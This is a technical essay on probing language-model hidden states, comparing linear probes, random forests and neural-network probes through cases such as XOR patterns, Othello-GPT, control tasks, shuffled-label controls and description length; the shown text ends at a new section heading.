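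Rotating the hidden states reveals little when the only probe is linear. *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs and found recurring functional patterns*, a 2026 thread on the Hugging Face forum, reports that linear probes kept almost all their accuracy after rotation. It presents this as strong evidence that the information lies in the geometry of the hidden states instead of in individual coordinates. A reply pointed out that a retrained linear probe is expected to keep its accuracy, whereas the accuracy of a probe with its old weights can collapse. The original post also reports that permuting the features destroyed most of the signal. Applying the same permutation to every row would not have hurt a retrained linear probe either, so that control presumably shuffled each row differently or left the probe's weights fixed.

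Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared random forests and other tree-based methods with neural networks on 45 real datasets. The tree-based methods did better, but randomly rotating the data reversed the ranking. The likely reason *TabPFN* (2022) gives is that each column of an ordinary table, such as age or sex, usually means something by itself, and a rotation mixes the columns together.

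Much of random forests' reputation comes from their results on tables like these, but hidden states are a different kind of data. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded datasets whose columns were all the same kind of signal and datasets with more than one column for every ten rows. They would have excluded a table of 1,600 Llama hidden states for both reasons.

The axes of a hidden state are also partly arbitrary. An engineer could rotate all of Llama's hidden states and adjust the weight matrices to compensate, and the model would produce the same text. A linear probe would score the same on both versions, but a forest might not. Training does make some coordinates special, since a few often take much larger values than the rest. But models store more features than they have coordinates by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition, so most concepts are unlikely to have a coordinate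 to themselves.

Rotating the data can also help a forest. *Regression Trees Know Calculus* (2024) tested trees and forests on eight benchmark datasets with no rotation, a random rotation, a rotation to the directions of greatest variance, and a rotation learned from the labels. The learned rotation did at least as well as the other options and sometimes much better. For a probe, the researcher would have to learn the rotation from the training rows alone, for the same reason as with feature selection.

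### A band in the middle of one coordinate

A random forest can easily read some patterns that a linear probe cannot. Suppose coordinate 812 follows a standard normal distribution and a noun is plural when the value is between −0.67 and 0.67. That range covers half the nouns, and the singular nouns have values on either side of it.

A linear probe can use only one threshold. If the threshold is at one edge of the band of plural nouns, the probe correctly labels all the plural nouns and half the singular ones, for an accuracy of 75%. Standard training won't reach even that accuracy. The data are symmetrical, so the cross-entropy is the same for a weight of 3 as for −3, and it is lowest at a weight of zero, where the probe gives every noun a probability of 0.5. The AUROC is 0.5 with any weight, because half the singular nouns rank above the band and half below it.

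A tree needs two comparisons to separate the singular nouns from the plural ones. Splitting at −0.67 separates a quarter of the nouns, all singular, and leaves a group that is two-thirds plural. This lowers the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0.333, so the algorithm may well choose this split if the random draw includes coordinate 812. A second split at 0.67 separates the remaining singular nouns from the plural ones. However, feature selection with an F-test would usually discard the coordinate before the tree is trained, because the two classes have the same mean.

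The forest's advantage disappears if the band runs along a slanted direction. Suppose a noun is plural when the sum of all 4,096 coordinates, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, is between −0.67 and 0.67. Each coordinate then has the same average in both classes, and its variance differs by only about 0.04%, which is too little for a split on one coordinate to detect in 1,600 rows. The linear probe also fails, for the same reason as before. A random forest can therefore miss a nonlinear concept that another probe could detect, such as a small neural network or a probe that squares a weighted sum.

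### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two yes-or-no conditions is true when exactly one of them holds. Suppose coordinates 17 and 905 are each positive half the time, independently, and a noun is plural when exactly one of the two is positive. A plot of the two coordinates would show plural nouns in two opposite corners and singular nouns in the other two, so no straight line could separate them. The best line cuts off one corner and classifies 75% of the nouns correctly, but standard training again leaves the linear probe with weights of zero.

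A tree with two levels can represent the rule perfectly by splitting on coordinate 17 and then splitting both halves on coordinate 905. But the algorithm chooses the first split based only on how much that split reduces impurity. About half of the 800 training nouns with a positive value of coordinate 17 are plural, and so are about half of the other 800, so splitting on coordinate 17 leaves the impurity at 0.5. Splitting on coordinate 905 doesn't help either until the tree has split on 17.

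If the data contained only these two coordinates, the tree would eventually split on one of them and then on the other. With 4,096 coordinates, the algorithm picks whichever noise coordinate best fits the sample. A given split has about a 1 in 2,048 chance of using one of the two relevant coordinates, so only about one path in 200 would use either of them in ten splits. Even then, the tree would have to pick the other coordinate at a later split.

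*Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) proves that on an XOR dataset the greedy tree algorithm makes its first split at random. A perfect tree with two levels exists, but a greedy tree of that size makes at least one error with probability $1-1/N$, where $N$ is the number of rows. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, show that greedy trees need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates to learn XOR, and that the same lower bound applies to random forests. The data contain enough information to learn XOR from far fewer examples. Searching through whole trees would require a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of coordinates, but this search is computationally infeasible.

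Tan and colleagues also identify which interactions a greedy tree can learn. If each condition is written as $+1$ or $-1$, XOR becomes a product such as $x_1x_2$. A greedy tree can learn $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ because each term introduces at most one new variable: $x_1$ and $x_2$ each predict the label on their own, and $x_3$ becomes predictive once the tree has split on both. The product $x_1x_2$ alone is an obstacle because it introduces two variables at once, and neither is predictive until the tree has split on the other. The proofs assume independent two-valued coordinates, which hidden states don't have, but the same obstacle exists wherever neither coordinate predicts the label alone.

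Real concepts are rarely so perfectly balanced. If coordinate 17 also had a slight direct relation to plurality, the algorithm could use it to start learning the pattern. Tan and colleagues show that the number of examples needed then grows at least in proportion to $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the direct relation. Halving $\alpha$ therefore roughly quadruples the minimum number of examples.

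*Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests* (Blum, Hiabu and colleagues, 2024) simulated a smoother version with only six features. Two of them affected the outcome only through their product, and the other four had direct effects. With 500 rows, a tuned random forest had a mean squared error of 0.518, while Interaction Forests, a variant that can split on two features at once, had 0.151. Even with a million rows, the ordinary forest did worse than the variants did with 5,000. Restricting the random draw at each split, which forces the trees to try more features, didn't solve the problem either.

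Selecting features by their individual scores makes XOR even harder to detect. Each of the two coordinates has the same mean in both classes and zero mutual information with the label, although together they determine it completely. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) warn in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that a variable can be useless by itself and useful in combination with others. If the researcher keeps the 100 best-scoring coordinates of 4,096, each XOR coordinate has only about a 2.4% chance of being kept, and both are kept about once in 1,700 attempts. Unless both are kept, no classifier trained on the selected coordinates can learn the pattern.

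Small neural networks learn XOR more easily than random forests do. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that a network with one hidden layer can learn it from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of coordinates. Such a network computes several weighted sums and then combines them, so it doesn't need to find the two variables one at a time, and it can use directions that aren't aligned with the axes. The term "nonlinear probe" is too broad to be useful here because it covers both forests and small neural networks, which read different patterns.

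### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of probes disagreeing involves a previously unnoticed XOR. In the board game Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid, and each move flips every line of opposing discs trapped between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. It has eight layers and 512 coordinates, and each token is one of the 60 squares where a player can move.

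Nothing in the training data described the board, the colours or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing all games that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings. Its error rate on games with that opening was 0.02%.

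They then trained a probe for each square to predict whether it was black, white or empty. The linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer did far better, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. Their error rate on the untrained network was about 25%, so they weren't simply computing the board from the list of moves.

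About 53% of squares in the data are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned each disc a colour at random would be right about 76% of the time. The best linear probe was right 79.6% of the time, so the linear probes seem to have learned which squares were occupied and almost nothing about colour.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used the board state. They adjusted its hidden states until the neural-network probe classified one square as a different colour, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the hidden states alone. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce. They concluded that the model had a representation of the board that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

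In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda doubted this. He reasoned that if models generally store features along directions, the probe should be calculating the colours from simpler linear features. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted this too, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, expected a genuinely nonlinear code. Nanda noticed neurons that were active on every other move. On odd moves, one of them seemed to detect a white disc on one square and a black disc on another, and on even moves the reverse.

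The model plays both sides, so what matters for a legal move is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Colour depends on that and on whose turn it is:

| | Disc is "mine" | Disc is "theirs" |
|---|---|---|
| Black to play | black | white |
| White to play | white | black |

Disc colour is an XOR of whether the disc is "mine" and whether black is to play. The disc is white when exactly one of these is true. The direction that indicates a black disc on one move therefore indicates a white disc on the next. These opposite signals cancel over a whole game, so a linear probe fails to recover colour.

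Nanda showed this by training separate linear probes on odd and even moves. Both probes were nearly perfect, and their weights were nearly opposite. Fixing one input of an XOR leaves a linear pattern in the other, so the same check works for any concept where a researcher can guess the second variable.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained one linear probe on all moves with the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty". They also edited the hidden states, this time by adding a single vector at each layer.

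| Probe and labels | Accuracy at best layer | Average errors after flipping a disc |
|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 75.0% | not tested |
| Neural network; black, white, empty | 98.7% | 0.12 |
| Linear; "mine", "theirs", "empty" | 99.6% | 0.10 |

Without an edit, the average was 2.72 errors. The simplest probe became the most accurate once the labels matched the variables the model uses. A more complex edit worked no better than the simplest one.

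Nanda's explanation for the original result is that the neural-network probe read "mine" and whose turn it was from the model, then computed the XOR itself. This is a conjecture, but it fits the evidence well. The comparison with an untrained network could not have revealed this, because it shows that the trained model contributed something, but not whether that was the colours themselves or the information needed to calculate them.

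The original data were sound and the hidden states did encode the board, but the claim about the form of that encoding changed. Information about colour was present but not linearly accessible, and the model used a different variable. Nanda and colleagues call the general danger "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. It could count as a nonlinear code for distance or as a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

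None of these papers reports results from a random forest, but a forest would probably have predicted the colours poorly. It would have had to learn the XOR, and the directions for "mine" may well be spread across many of the 512 coordinates. A researcher who tried only a linear probe and a forest could have concluded that the model did not encode colour.

Later work has mostly supported the linear account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven families of models on the game, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board layout.

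Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the model often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. They suggest that, besides using the board, the model has shortcuts for nearly full boards. Even then, editing the encoded board changed the model's moves, so it was still using the board.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later used decision trees for a different purpose, to find neurons in Othello-GPT that follow simple rules about the state of the board. A tree can express a rule such as "this square is empty and that one is theirs" because the rule is a chain of yes-or-no questions about separate squares.

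### A feature hidden on purpose

In Othello-GPT, a gap between two probes led researchers to a simpler linear code. BlueDot's 2026 *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* produced the same kind of gap, but with a different explanation. BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, trained a small network to detect eight features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or contains a question. At one layer, the network represented seven of the features linearly. It represented the eighth in another form, which entrants had to find and explain.

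Entrants who discussed their solutions on the forum LessWrong started by comparing probes. Linear probes at the chosen layer, which has 64 coordinates, had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for seven of the eight features. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe scored 0.487 and a small neural network scored 0.987.

No XOR, AND or OR of two other features matches the "country" label better than chance. Othello-GPT gave reason to suspect an XOR, and one entrant checked all three combinations for each of the 21 pairs of the other seven features. The best match agreed with the label 51.2% of the time.

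The answer was that texts that mention a country lie in a band near the middle of the direction the network uses for food, while other texts lie towards either end. The sign of a text's position along this direction shows whether it mentions food, and the distance from the middle shows whether it mentions a country. The squared position alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. Another entrant found a fuller picture in two dimensions, where country texts lie around the centre of a disc and the angle indicates both food and sentiment.

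The network uses this code. When the second entrant moved texts without a country towards the centre, the network's answer changed to "country" 82.1% of the time. Moving texts with a country outwards reversed the answer 99.2% of the time. The other seven answers changed about 1% of the time.

The linear probe failed right after the layer's final step, which replaces every negative number with zero. Just before that step, a linear probe could read "country" well, almost entirely from 53 coordinates that were negative for nearly every text. The step erased them and left only the distance from the centre, which the next layer turned back into a linear signal. A researcher who used a linear probe only at this point would have missed a feature that the same kind of probe could read immediately before and after it.

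It is unclear how well a random forest would have done. The band runs along a mixture of coordinates, which is hard for trees to fit. But a small neural network reached 96.3% accuracy using only seven of the 64 coordinates, so a forest might have approximated the boundary.

BlueDot designed the network to be unusual, so the puzzle isn't evidence that ordinary models store features this way. But it shows that a large gap between a linear probe and a neural-network probe can have two different causes. Relabelling the data closed the gap in Othello-GPT, but no combination of the known labels closed it in BlueDot's network. The entrants had to work out the shape of the code and then test their answer by moving the hidden states.

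## The argument that a powerful probe learns the concept itself

The neural-network probe on Othello-GPT probably computed the disc colours itself, from simpler variables in the model. Many researchers suspect that a flexible enough probe could do this with almost any concept, so they distrust high scores from random forests and neural-network probes. Their argument has three steps:

1. A hidden state retains nearly all the information in the text so far.
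2. A flexible probe with enough labelled examples can work out the concept from that information.
3. The probe can therefore score well even if the model has done nothing to work out the concept.

### How much of the text a hidden state retains

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) comes close to proving the claim about retention. It proves that in models that read from left to right, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. A collision, where two prompts produce the same state, would require an exact coincidence among the weights. Random starting weights have zero probability of producing one, and ordinary training does not create one later. The paper also reports billions of comparisons between prompts on six models, with no collisions.

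The proof also covers untrained models. The last hidden state of a Llama with random weights identifies the whole prompt, so retaining the text is not evidence that a model has understood it.

A probe may not be able to use all this information. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt by trying candidate tokens one position at a time, but it needs the hidden states at every position. They left efficient recovery from the last hidden state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to the computation needed to find the text, since only one text fits the hidden states.

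An algorithm that recovers text this way can run the model any number of times. A random forest has only 1,600 labelled rows to learn from, and it usually can't learn even the XOR of two coordinates among 4,096. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) makes the argument about probes that can approximate any function, and a 50-tree forest can't do that in practice.

The realistic danger is that a probe learns a concept that follows almost directly from something easy to read in the hidden state, especially which word the state belongs to. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb without using the word's role in the sentence.

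### What a powerful probe can hide

Suppose that in "one deer", attention copies "one" into the noun's vector at layer 2, but Llama only computes that "deer" is singular at layer 10. A linear probe might start to succeed at layer 10, while a powerful probe could combine "one" and "deer" itself and succeed from layer 2. The powerful probe's scores would then not show where Llama computes that the noun is singular.

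Probes can also score similarly on trained and untrained models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They probed ELMo, an older language model with two layers on top of its word vectors. For comparison, they also probed the output of an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input.

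| Hidden states | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 97.1% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 97.3% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 97.0% |

The more powerful probe gives almost the same score to all three, and the trained model's second layer scores slightly below the untrained network. The linear probe separates them only a little better.

The problem is less severe for concepts that depend on the rest of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's grammatical parent, such as the verb that a subject belongs to. The probe with one hidden layer scored 86.5% on the untrained network and 92.5% on ELMo's first layer. A powerful probe doesn't always change the conclusions. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), neural-network probes scored higher than linear ones but ranked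 the models in the same order, and their accuracy rose and fell at the same layers.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang responded by measuring how well a probe can memorise a label for each word. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, drawn in proportion to how common each part of speech is, and used that label for every occurrence of the word. For example, "dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. Because the labels are random, the probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its label.

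This is a control task, and a probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Results for ELMo's first layer, with about 40,000 training sentences, were:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
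| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the extra capacity was useful almost entirely for memorising. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training to limit memorising, did not reliably help. Using fewer units, training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights worked better, though only at some settings.

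Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the words. The 10-unit probe could memorise much less than the 1,000-unit probe but scored only 0.1 points lower on the real labels, so the larger probe may not have relied much on memorised words.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the neural-network probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular label. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the neural network detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately, then combined them. If so, the probe itself built the category from simpler features, as the argument predicts.

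They don't conclude that researchers should always use the simplest probe. In predicting grammatical parents, neural-network probes remained the most accurate even after tuning for selectivity, at 92.8% compared with 91.0% for the simpler probe. The simpler probe could not extract some of the information about sentence structure.

### Linear probes can memorise too

The linear probe above gave 71.2% of words their random labels, which takes a good deal of memorization. This is evidence against the view, usual among supporters of the argument, that linear probes are too weak to learn a concept by themselves.

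Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labellings a linear rule can fit. Take $N$ points in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane. A linear probe with $m$ adjustable numbers can separate the two classes perfectly for this share of all possible labellings:

$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

In a plane, a linear probe has two weights and a constant, so $m=3$. It can fit all 8 labellings of three points and 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the four points form a square, the two labellings it can't fit are the XOR patterns.

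With Llama's 4,096 coordinates, $m$ is 4,097. The share of labellings that a linear probe can fit is 1 for up to 4,097 points and doesn't fall to one half until 8,194. A linear probe with 1,600 training rows can therefore fit any labelling of them perfectly, including a random one. A forest of fully grown trees can fit nearly any labelling of those rows too, so accuracy on the training rows doesn't distinguish the two probes.

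Fitting coin-flip labels on the training rows helps a probe with new rows only if the two sets have something in common, and here they share words. If the hidden states for "dog" are similar across sentences, a probe that learns to label "dog" plural in eight sentences will usually do the same in a ninth. A linear probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers has plenty of room to memorise a label for each of a few hundred nouns.

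Whether a probe has low capacity depends on how many coordinates it uses and how many different words it has to memorise, as well as on its functional form. A linear probe on all 4,096 coordinates might even memorise nouns better than a forest does, because the information that identifies a noun is probably spread over many coordinates, and a forest detects such patterns poorly because each split tests only one coordinate.

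### Building a control task for a forest

Hewitt and Liang's design can also be used with forests, although they did not test them. For grammatical number, suppose the 2,000 sentences contain 200 noun forms, counting "dog" and "dogs" separately, with ten sentences for each form.

1. The researcher puts eight sentences for each form in the training rows and two in the test rows, so that every form appears in both.
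2. The researcher labels a random half of the 200 forms "plural" and the other half "singular", and gives each form the same label in all ten sentences.
3. The researcher repeats the whole procedure with these labels, including feature selection, and keeps the number of trees and every other setting the same.
4. The forest's accuracy on the real test labels minus its accuracy on the random ones is its selectivity.
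5. The researcher repeats this with several random assignments and averages the results, because any one assignment can agree with the real labels more or less often than expected.

Repeating the feature selection for the random labels matters because the 100 coordinates that best predict grammatical number may contain little information about which noun is present. A forest restricted to those coordinates would do badly on the random labels, which would inflate its selectivity.

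Training and test rows also have to share nouns. Otherwise the training rows contain no information about a new noun's random label, and every probe scores about 50%. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) had this problem with short word sequences that did not overlap between training and test data. The control probes did worse than a constant guess, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, argues that control tasks don't apply to data split this way.

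That seems right for word memorisation, because holding out nouns prevents it. But a forest could still compute plurality from the final "s" of a noun that wasn't in its training data. A researcher could test for this by assigning random labels to final letters instead of whole words. Held-out nouns end in the same letters as training nouns, so the forest could still learn this control task.

The most obvious way to make a forest less powerful is to limit the depth of its trees. A tree limited to a depth of five has at most 32 leaves, so about six of the 200 nouns share each leaf. With random labels, the majority label in a leaf of six is right for about 66% of its nouns on average.

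However, each of the 50 trees groups the nouns differently. If the groupings were independent, and each noun always reached the same leaf of a given tree, a majority vote would give about 99% of the nouns their random label. The true figure would be lower, because the groupings of real trees overlap and a noun can reach different leaves in different contexts. Still, a forest of shallow trees can memorise far more than any one of its trees.

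Keeping fewer coordinates makes the trees more alike, which should reduce this effect. But even ten coordinates, each split at one threshold, divide the space into 1,024 boxes, more than enough for 200 nouns. Discarding coordinates also discards evidence if the concept is spread over all of them. Researchers can't infer a forest's capacity from its settings, so they need to measure its accuracy on a control task. Li and Subramani measured selectivity across 25 models.

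### Shuffled labels

Many studies shuffle the labels example by example, which looks like a similar control but measures something else. "Dog" may then be labeled plural in one sentence and singular in the next, and the label of a test row is unrelated to anything in the training rows. Even a probe that memorized every training row would score 50% on the test rows of a balanced two-class task, so chance accuracy on this control doesn't show that the probe has low capacity.

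In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2% on labels shuffled across whole sequences, where chance is 50%. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in an image benchmark a random answer and tested the probes by cross-validation. It reports selectivity above 25 points and concludes that its result is not an artefact of the type of probe. If each question appeared only once, no probe could have learned the random answers, so this selectivity would be little more than accuracy minus chance.

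Shuffling the labels is still useful for finding leaks. If feature selection uses the test rows, accuracy on them will be well above 50% even with shuffled labels.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) used shuffling to argue that their probes did not learn the concepts themselves. They trained linear probes to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in short texts. Another language model wrote the texts in pairs with similar sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. For ambition, they had 11,854 texts, and the best Llama-3-8B probes in their summary were 92% accurate.

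Randomising the training labels reduced accuracy on the original test set to about 50% at every layer of all seven models. Replacing the training texts with random tokens also reduced it to about 50%. These results rule out a probe that succeeds without any relation between hidden states and labels. But a probe that computes ambition from the words would also fail both tests, because it needs correct labels and meaningful texts.

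Their experiment with smaller probes is more informative. They compressed each hidden state to between 1 and 4,096 numbers, using the directions along which the hidden states for a separate set of texts varied most. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe scored 74% with 20 numbers, 80% with 80 and 91% with all 4,096. A linear probe on 80 numbers has little capacity, so a fairly simple rule must be enough for 80% accuracy.

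The rule could be simple because certain words indicate the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that a linear probe reached 87% accuracy on the average of the text's word vectors, before any of the model's 32 layers had processed them. Most of the accuracy on short texts was therefore available from the words alone.

They then tested the probes on stories of 32 sentences, only two of which contained the concept. The output of the probe on the latest word's hidden state rose and fell with the concept, while the probe on the running average of all the hidden states lost the pattern. They take this as evidence that the model does more than collect words. But the running average included every earlier sentence, which inevitably diluted the concept. An average over only the current sentence would have been a fairer comparison. They acknowledge as a limitation that some of the accuracy may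 be due to the probe.

Shuffling can test for a shortcut if the researcher shuffles within the right groups. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from Llama-3.1 8B's written reasoning and copied each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They trained a linear probe to predict which copied states would lead to the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning did so more often, so the probe could have scored well just by estimating a state's position.

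They tested this in two ways, and averaged the results over 25 reasoning tasks:

| Labels | AUROC at layer 29 |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 |
| One random label for each position | 0.615 |
| Real labels shuffled among states at the same position | 0.552 |

Researchers can test how well a probe reads position by giving each position a random label and training the probe to predict it, just as they can test how well it reads words by giving each word a random label. They can also shuffle the real labels among examples at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate the same, so a probe that used only position would keep its advantage. Most of the real probe's advantage disappeared after this shuffling, so position explains only a small part of it. The same method works for any shortcut researchers can name, such as text length or topic.

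### Untrained models as a baseline

A control task runs the probe on the same model with different labels. The researcher can also run it with the original labels on an untrained copy of the model, which has random weights. If the probe does as well on that copy, its accuracy is little evidence of what the model learned in training.

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, used this baseline to study text genres in Mistral-7B. They averaged the model's internal values over each passage and trained a range of standard classifiers on the averages, with mostly default settings. They scored the classifiers by macro F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and weights all genres equally. The best classifiers reached 0.98 on five genres of text that Mistral had written and 0.71 on eight categories of web text. Classifiers trained on internal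 values from a version of Mistral with random parameters did consistently worse.

They call this a control task, although the labels are real. The comparison shows that Mistral's trained weights make genre easier to read. They also claim that beating the baseline means the probes use true representations instead of spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, because training could also make a spurious clue easier to read. For instance, a classifier could recognise code by its distinctive punctuation, without using a general concept of genre.

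The choice of untrained model also matters. Randomising every parameter of Mistral randomises its word vectors too, so trained word vectors alone might account for part of the gap. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which makes it a stricter test of what the later layers add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using several baselines, including partly trained models and models with only some blocks reset, because each tests something different.

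That paper takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social perception in a dead fish. In a similar demonstration, a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT model with random weights. Alain and Bengio's linear probes on random layers had already classified handwritten digits better than chance. Beating chance is therefore a low standard, and the gap in probe accuracy between the trained and untrained models is more informative.

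### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a trained probe predicts the labels, but not how much training data or complexity it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed using description length to measure both the quality of the probe and the data or complexity needed to achieve it. Suppose Alice knows the hidden states and their labels, and Bob knows only the hidden states. The description length is the number of bits Alice has to send for Bob to know all the labels.

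The easier of their two methods sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. With $K$ possible labels, $t_1$ examples in the first block and $S$ blocks, the total is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1\mid\text{hidden states})$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks gives to the correct labels. For singular and plural, a label costs 1 bit without a probe. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, it costs only 0.15 bits, but at 0.1 it costs 3.3 bits. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples saves bits on nearly the whole dataset, whereas one that has to memorise each word saves little until late.

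Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a neural-network probe that has two hidden layers:

| ELMo hidden states | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took far more bits to encode. Eight of ten probe designs were more accurate on the random labels when using these vectors, but the description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Their second method, which also encodes the probe's weights, gave similar results.

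Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on an untrained version that kept the trained word vectors. The labels took 192 kilobits with the trained model and 294 with the untrained one. But for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the second method gave the trained model's second layer a slightly longer code than the untrained model's, 56.8 kilobits against 54.3.

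The block method needs one adjustment to work with a forest. If all 50 fully grown trees vote for the wrong label, the forest gives the correct label a probability of zero, and the code becomes infinitely long. Adding one imaginary vote for each class raises the lowest possible probability to 1/52, so no label takes more than 5.7 bits to encode.

A short code still doesn't show that the model worked out the concept, because a probe that learned an easy rule, such as "plural if the noun ends in s", would also give a short code. The length also depends on the probe. If a concept lies along a direction that mixes all 4,096 coordinates, a forest might need a long code for something the model stores simply.

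### Does control accuracy measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) dispute this in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared a linear probe and a neural-network probe with a method that trains a prefix of artificial tokens so that the model itself outputs the answer. They ran all three on OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

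| Method | Trained, real labels | Trained, random labels | Untrained, real labels | Untrained, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Neural-network probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Accuracy on the random labels depends on the model as well as the probe. It differed between the two models, falling from 69.6% to 45.7% for the neural-network probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear one. To give "dog" its random label, a probe first has to recognise "dog", and trained hidden states make this easier.

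The objection is correct, and it limits what researchers can compare. If a forest and a linear probe read the same hidden states, they receive the same information about word identity, so a difference in control accuracy reflects the probes. Comparing layers or models is riskier. The linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 26.0 on the first, even though its accuracy on the real labels was slightly lower on the second. Selectivity rose because word identity was harder to recover from the second layer, so the increase doesn't mean that this layer represents parts of speech better.

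Hewitt and Liang partly anticipated this. They compare probes to "craftspeople", whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill. They attribute the difference between ELMo's layers to how easily a probe can read word identity.

Li and colleagues prefer to test probes on untrained models. The trained prefix looks best on this test because it learned almost nothing from random weights. But a prefix works by steering the model's own processing, so it may fail on an untrained model because that model does no useful processing to steer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reason needs further study.

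The two baselines are more informative together. On the untrained GPT-2, the neural-network probe scored 47.9% on the real labels, far above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common label. It also scored 45.7% on the random labels, so recognising words could account for nearly all of that accuracy. On the trained model, the gap between real and random labels was 24.4 points. Word memorisation alone would not explain that gap, although the probe could still have computed part of speech from other clues.

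## The argument that a linear probe is too weak a test

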